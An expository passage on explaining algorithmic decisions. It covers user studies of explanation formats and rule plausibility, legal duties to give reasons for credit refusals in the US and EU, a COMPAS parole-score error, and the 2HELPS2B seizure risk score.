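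In the experiments by Bogani and colleagues, overall trust ratings were similar whether or not people saw concepts. Compared with people who saw only the system's answers, those who changed concepts agreed less that it could outperform a human novice. They may have lost confidence because they noticed wrongly detected concepts, in which case lower trust was reasonable.

More detailed advice can improve people's decisions without helping them judge which advice is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) used an AI system that was right on 75 percent of trials and measured appropriate reliance, the share of trials on which people followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice. Appropriate reliance was 61.8 percent when people saw only the overall advice and 66.9 percent when they also saw separate advice for each type of input and explanations in words. People with the fuller advice were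 no better at telling right advice from wrong. They scored higher because they followed the advice more often and most of it was right. Someone who followed all of the advice would have caught none of the errors but still scored 75 percent, more than any group achieved.

People often like rules, but that is weak evidence that rules change their decisions. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), participants rated rule-based explanations the easiest to understand and the most satisfying of three styles, but these explanations had no significant effect on how often people agreed with the model or how confident they were in their decisions. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, 12 people called rule-based explanations useful and easy to understand. Another 12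 found them hard to understand and complained that the rules came without reasons. A debt cutoff, for example, may be chosen only because it fits past cases.

People may benefit from a format they dislike. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) compared three ways of explaining an artificial agent's behaviour to 30 people. Decision trees took the longest to use and were the least popular, but people who saw them made fewer mistakes in a row than people who saw written explanations or maps of important features. The trees may have helped people work out why the previous decision had been wrong.

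### When longer rules seem more plausible

Designers usually assume that people prefer short rules. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) tested this by showing people pairs of rules and asking which was more plausible. In one pair, one rule classed a mushroom as edible because its odour was anise, and the other did so based on four other properties. The rules in a pair mostly covered similar numbers of cases and were about equally accurate. The study collected nearly 3,000 judgements from 390 people, and about 1,000 of those judgements came from the first experiment.

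The correlations below run from −1 to 1, and a positive figure means that people favoured the longer rule. The right-hand column is for other participants, who first had to answer questions on the logical meaning of "and":

| Subject of the rules | First experiment | After questions on "and" |
|---|---|---|
| Poisonous and edible mushrooms | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Quality of life in cities | 0.20 | −0.03 |
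| Traffic accidents | 0.05 | – |
| Film ratings | −0.01 | – |

People preferred longer rules on two subjects and had no clear preference on the other two. Some of them may have misread "and". "Friends and colleagues came to the party" usually means that both groups came, whereas a rule with AND applies only to people who are both. In the groups whose entry quiz included questions on this, 31 percent of people failed the quiz for cities and 44 percent for mushrooms, compared with 11 and 13 percent in the groups without those questions. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but not for mushrooms. Fürnkranz and colleagues suggest joining complete statements, which are harder to misread. For example, a lender could write "the applicant has a steady job and the applicant's debt is low".

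They also connect the preference for longer rules with a well-known error of judgement. After reading about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, though this is impossible. But preferring a longer rule need not be an error, because an extra condition can make a rule more accurate. For the lender, low debt and a steady job together guarantee approval, but low debt alone does not. In the experiment, the paired rules were about equally accurate, so the extra conditions did little to improve accuracy.

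Prior knowledge may affect how much detail people want. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a study in which medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred a model that gave a weight to every attribute. In another, 100 students found larger models easier to understand when the subject was familiar and smaller ones easier when it was unfamiliar. But Huysmans and colleagues found that larger models made people slower, less accurate and less confident. These results can all be true, because finding a rule convincing is different from being able to apply it.

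Showing people how well a rule performs can also mislead them. In one pair of rules, a rule about English-language films was right for 518 of 995 films, or 52 percent, and a longer rule was right for 29 of 55, or 53 percent. The smaller sample makes the second percentage much less certain. When Fürnkranz and colleagues showed such figures, people favoured rules with higher percentages, but the number of films used to calculate a percentage had no detectable effect on their choice.

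## Reasons for decisions in credit, courts and medicine

A US lender that refuses a loan must by law give reasons, and some true statements about the decision don't meet that requirement. European law, parole boards and hospitals have their own standards. Each field raises the question of whether the stated reason must be what actually determined the decision or need only be a helpful account of it.

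### What lenders must tell refused applicants

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the reasons a lender gives to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender can't just cite its internal policy or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, the written notice must either contain the reasons or tell applicants that they have 60 days to request them and will then receive them within 30 days.

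The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, sets out the details in an official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If an application passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses it, the reasons must come from the officer's review. The lender must disclose every principal reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. However, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so the notice can list "length of residence" without saying that it was too short.

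US credit law therefore requires lenders to give the actual reasons for a refusal, but they only have to name the factors. Taking those reasons from a surrogate, a readable model that imitates the network, is risky because the same refusal can result from different factors in the two models. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) lists steps lenders can take, including checking that an explanation technique is reliable in the setting where they use it.

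Even a rule-based model doesn't automatically provide a lawful reason for a decision. In the lender's rule set, every refusal comes from the default, which applies when no approval rule does. Citing the default would tell applicants only that they didn't qualify, and Regulation B doesn't accept that kind of statement. The lender has to work out which unmet conditions kept the approval rules from applying.

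### Reason codes from a scorecard

Lenders that use scorecards usually explain their decisions with reason codes, short standard phrases that each correspond to a scored factor. The CFPB accepts two methods for choosing the codes, along with any other that gives substantially similar results. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average. One uses the average among applicants who just passed, and the other uses the average among all applicants.

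Take the lender's weighted rules, which give 2 points for each of three facts and approve anyone with at least 4. A refused applicant has a steady job, high debt and a late payment. Suppose that 90 percent of the applicants who just passed have a steady job, 70 percent have low debt and 40 percent have no late payments. Among all applicants, the shares are 80, 50 and 60 percent:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
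|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 2 | 1.8 | none | 1.6 | none |
| Low debt | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| No late payments | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

For the same applicant and scorecard, one method ranks debt first and the other ranks late payments first. The order therefore depends partly on who else applied. This does little harm if the notice gives both reasons, but it matters when a scorecard has many factors and the notice can list only a few.

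Regulation B sets no maximum number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. Four may be too few to explain the decision fully. Suppose a scorecard gives one point for each of ten facts and approves anyone with five points. Only six or more missing facts guarantee a refusal, so every sufficient reason lists six missing facts. If an applicant with no points fixed all four problems listed in the notice, the lender would still refuse the loan.

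### A refusal notice

For the applicant with a steady job, a debt ratio of 0.41 and one late payment, the central part of the notice could be very short:

```
We have refused your application for a loan.
Principal reasons:
  1. Debt repayments as a share of income
  2. Late payment in the past twelve months
```

The notice must also include the lender's name and address, a statement of the law against discrimination in lending, and the name and address of the federal agency that oversees the lender's compliance. If the lender learned of the late payment from a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to disclose that it used outside information. If it used a credit score, it must disclose the score and usually up to four key factors behind it. The lender must still give its own reasons, and "information in your credit report" would not be specific enough.

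The lender's rules make it possible to tell the applicant more:

```
Repayments take 41 percent of your income. Our limit is 40 percent.
You made one late payment in the past twelve months. Our limit is none.
If either had been within its limit, we would have approved the loan.
```

The first two lines give the sufficient reason for the refusal, and the last gives the contrastive reasons. Regulation B doesn't require the limits or the last line, but they are probably the most useful parts for someone who wants to reapply.

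### Reason codes from a constrained network

Lenders can also get reason codes from a neural network if its training restricts how the inputs may affect the score. Equifax, one of the three large US credit bureaus, announced such a system, NeuroDecision, in 2018. In its networks, each input can change the score in only one direction, so if an extra late payment lowers one applicant's score, it can't raise another's.

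This constraint matters because a notice doesn't have to specify whether a factor was too high or too low. An applicant who reads "length of employment" will assume that theirs was too short. In an unconstrained network, longer employment could have lowered the score, and the applicant would draw the wrong conclusion from a technically correct notice.

Equifax's patent *Optimizing Neural Networks for Risk Assessment* describes a way to calculate the codes. It gives every input its best possible value, then replaces one input with the applicant's own value and measures how far the score falls:

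shortfall of factor i = f(all best values) − f(all best values except the applicant's own value for i)

The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. The lender's small network with hidden units A and B meets the constraint for yes-or-no answers, since changing a no to a yes never lowers its score. With three yeses the score is 2.5, and single noes have these effects:

| Answer changed to no | Score | Shortfall |
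|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Low debt | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| No late payments | 0.5 | 2.0 |

An applicant whose only favorable factor is low debt would therefore see the late payment listed before the job. This order comes from the network's weights, not from the lender's policy, which counts the two equally. The equivalent network with the score J + D + P − 1.5 gives every factor a shortfall of 1.

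The method also measures each factor for an otherwise ideal applicant instead of the real one. For an applicant with three "no" answers, it gives the missing job a shortfall of 1.5, yet adding a steady job alone would leave the score unchanged at −1.5. The codes are better evidence than a surrogate's because they come from the network that makes the decision and identify inputs it uses, but they don't show which facts determined a particular refusal.

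### US guidance in late 2026

US lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, although regulators have withdrawn some of their clearest statements on this duty. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders must give specific reasons even when a complex algorithm prevents them from identifying those reasons accurately. A later circular, first released in September 2023 (CFPB, 2024), covered the checklist of reasons on the agency's sample forms. DSNews reported that lenders couldn't simply tick boxes on the list if the boxes didn't accurately tell consumers why they had been refused. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Lenders lost an explicit interpretation for AI, but the duty comes from the Act and regulation that the circulars interpreted.

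Bank supervisors have also revised their guidance. In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, joined the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in replacing earlier guidance on model risk. On 4 November, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners whose title is the administration's new term for all AI. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework creates no enforceable requirements and does not change banks' legal obligations. The framework does acknowledge that opaque systems may make an outcome harder to explain.

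Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the OCC's AI guidance for banks doesn't address the risk of AI models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The group also wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. Regulation B already entitles refused applicants to reasons, but applicants who receive a plausible list of factors can't tell whether the model used them, so the audits would add more than the guarantee.

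Colorado will require more than a list of factors. From 1 January 2027, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026), banks must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data the AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state has since adopted rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection. Seeing the data helps an applicant find a wrong entry, but without the rule behind the decision, the applicant still can't tell whether the entry affected it.

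### The European ruling on credit scores

A dispute over a mobile phone contract led to the most detailed European statement on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian operator refused a customer known as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month (*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR*, 2025). The operator relied on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, even though CK's credit score was good. An Austrian court found that the company had not given CK meaningful information about the logic involved (SCL, *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, 2025).

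In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires for automated credit assessments. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable people to understand and challenge the decision. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* adds that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. Providing a complex formula doesn't satisfy this duty, because few people could understand it. The court suggested that it may be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

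European law requires an account that is both true of the actual procedure and intelligible. Exact rules can be unintelligible if there are thousands of them, as with Lal and Mithal's census network. The last line of the lender's longer notice is close to what the court suggested. A lender can give this kind of contrastive reason without a rule-based model, by changing one input to a network and running it again. But the company also has to explain the procedure as a whole, and the result of one change reveals little about that.

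Trade secrets don't remove the duty. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains that a company that considers the information secret must give it to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. But good explanations can also reveal secrets. If enough applicants hear that a debt ratio of 40 percent would have been acceptable, a competitor can infer the cutoff. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* presents a method for choosing explanations that are true of a rule-based model but reveal as little as possible about the rest of it.

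### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The organisation that used the system must provide these explanations. The right covers decisions based on most kinds of high-risk system listed in Annex III, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. As worded, the Article applies even when a loan officer makes the final decision, as long as that decision is based on the system's output.

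It is less clear when people can use this right. The AI Omnibus, an amending law the EU published in July 2026, moved the starting date of Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to apply already.

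But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that until December 2027 it has no high-risk system and so owes no explanation under Article 86. An applicant could reply that the Article refers directly to the list in Annex III. Until a court or the European Commission settles the point, refused applicants have a stronger claim under the GDPR if the decision was automated.

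The Act's wording also allows a fairly general answer. A lender could say, "The score was the main element of our decision, and debt was the main element of the score." This describes the system's role, but it isn't enough to determine the decision or show the applicant what would have reversed it.

### An error in a parole score

Rebecca Wexler's *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017) describes how a New York State parole board refused to release Glenn Rodriguez in 2016, despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, after COMPAS gave him a high risk score. Rodriguez found a wrong answer on the questionnaire behind the score, to a question about whether he appeared to have notable disciplinary issues. His recent record was clean. The company that makes COMPAS treats the weights of its inputs as a trade secret, so he couldn't show how the error affected his score or persuade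 anyone to correct it. In 2017 he went back to the board with the same faulty score and had to argue for release in spite of it. The board agreed, and he left prison that May.

With a published scoring rule, Rodriguez could have corrected the answer, added up the points again and seen how much the error raised his score, if at all. The CORELS rule list, which Rudin reports is about as accurate as COMPAS, uses only age, sex and the number of prior offences, so an error about prison discipline couldn't affect it. Short rules also give clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If each entry has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a form with 130 entries has a 73 percent chance of at least one error, compared with 3 percent for a form with three entries.

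A checkable rule wouldn't have prevented the wrong answer, though, and might not have led to its correction. Whether someone "appears" to have notable disciplinary issues is partly a matter of judgement, so officials could have defended the entry even if they could see the points. The rule also wouldn't have shown how much the board relied on the score. Board members can refuse parole for other reasons, so a lower score might not have changed their decision in 2016.

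US courts have treated access to the inputs as an important safeguard. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing even though the tool's maker kept the calculation secret. The court noted that defendants could check the answers used to produce their scores. This may not be enough, since Rodriguez found the wrong answer in his assessment but could do little about it. The court also held that a score can't be the determining factor in a sentence and that judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

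The law here therefore requires the judge to explain the sentence, but not how the model produced its score. This protects defendants from being sentenced on a score alone. But a high score can influence how serious the judge's independent reasons seem before the judge lists them, even if those reasons are sufficient. New York took a different approach when it amended its parole regulations in 2017. If the board denies release contrary to a risk score, it must identify the part of the assessment it departed from and give an individualized reason. This makes disagreement with the score visible, but a board that follows a wrong score doesn't have to give such an explanation.

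### A point score for seizures

Doctors have more freedom to depart from a model, and a simple point score can show them where to do so. Many seriously ill patients have seizures without visible convulsions. Hospitals can detect them by recording the brain's electrical activity (EEG) continuously, but equipment and specialists are scarce. The 2HELPS2B score estimates which patients are likely to have a seizure:

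| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| A periodic or rhythmic EEG pattern faster than 2 per second | 1 |
| Sporadic epileptic discharges | 1 |
| Certain periodic or rhythmic patterns, mostly on one side of the brain | 1 |
| Extra sharp, fast or rhythmic activity on top of a pattern | 1 |
| An earlier seizure | 1 |
| Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges | 2 |

Struck and colleagues (2017) developed the score from 5,427 recordings of 4,772 patients, in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*. A program searched for small whole-number points that fit the outcomes well. The total converts into a risk through the same S-shaped curve that softens a cut:

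risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − points))

The estimated risk of a seizure is 5 percent for 0 points, 12 percent for 1, 27 percent for 2, 50 percent for 3 and 73 percent for 4. These estimates differed from the observed rates by 2.7 percentage points on average. A patient who had a seizure received a higher score than one who didn't about 82 percent of the time, counting ties as half.

Struck and colleagues (2020) later tested the score on 2,111 patients. Their results supported one hour of EEG for patients with 0 points, 12 hours for those with 1 point, and at least 24 hours for those with 2 or more. These durations are meant to keep the risk of a seizure after monitoring stops below about 5 percent. The studies tested how well the score predicts seizures, not whether doctors make better decisions when they disagree with it.

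A doctor can disagree with a single finding or with the conclusion. Suppose a patient has 3 points, one of them for a fast pattern that the doctor recognises as muscle interference. Without that point, the estimated risk falls from 50 to 27 percent. Another patient may have 0 points but have just stopped taking a drug that prevents seizures. The score doesn't include this, so the doctor can reasonably continue the recording. The short list of findings shows what the score has already counted, which helps the doctor avoid counting the same evidence twice. The EEG findings still require a trained reader, and two readers may disagree about them.

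Doctors generally don't have to tell patients a model's principal reasons, as US lenders must tell applicants. But US law gives makers of medical software an incentive to show the basis for a recommendation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if doctors can independently review that basis and don't have to rely primarily on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or signals such as an EEG, so a concept bottleneck for X-rays wouldn't qualify, even if its concepts were easy to read.

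Evidence of accuracy may matter more than any reason to a doctor who only wants to know whether to trust a prediction. But if the doctor uses the reason to adjust the prediction, the model must actually have based the prediction on it. In 2HELPS2B, removing a false finding removes exactly the points it contributed. If a network had produced the same estimate and a separate program had suggested the fast pattern as an explanation, the doctor who lowered the risk to 27 percent might be correcting for something the network never used.
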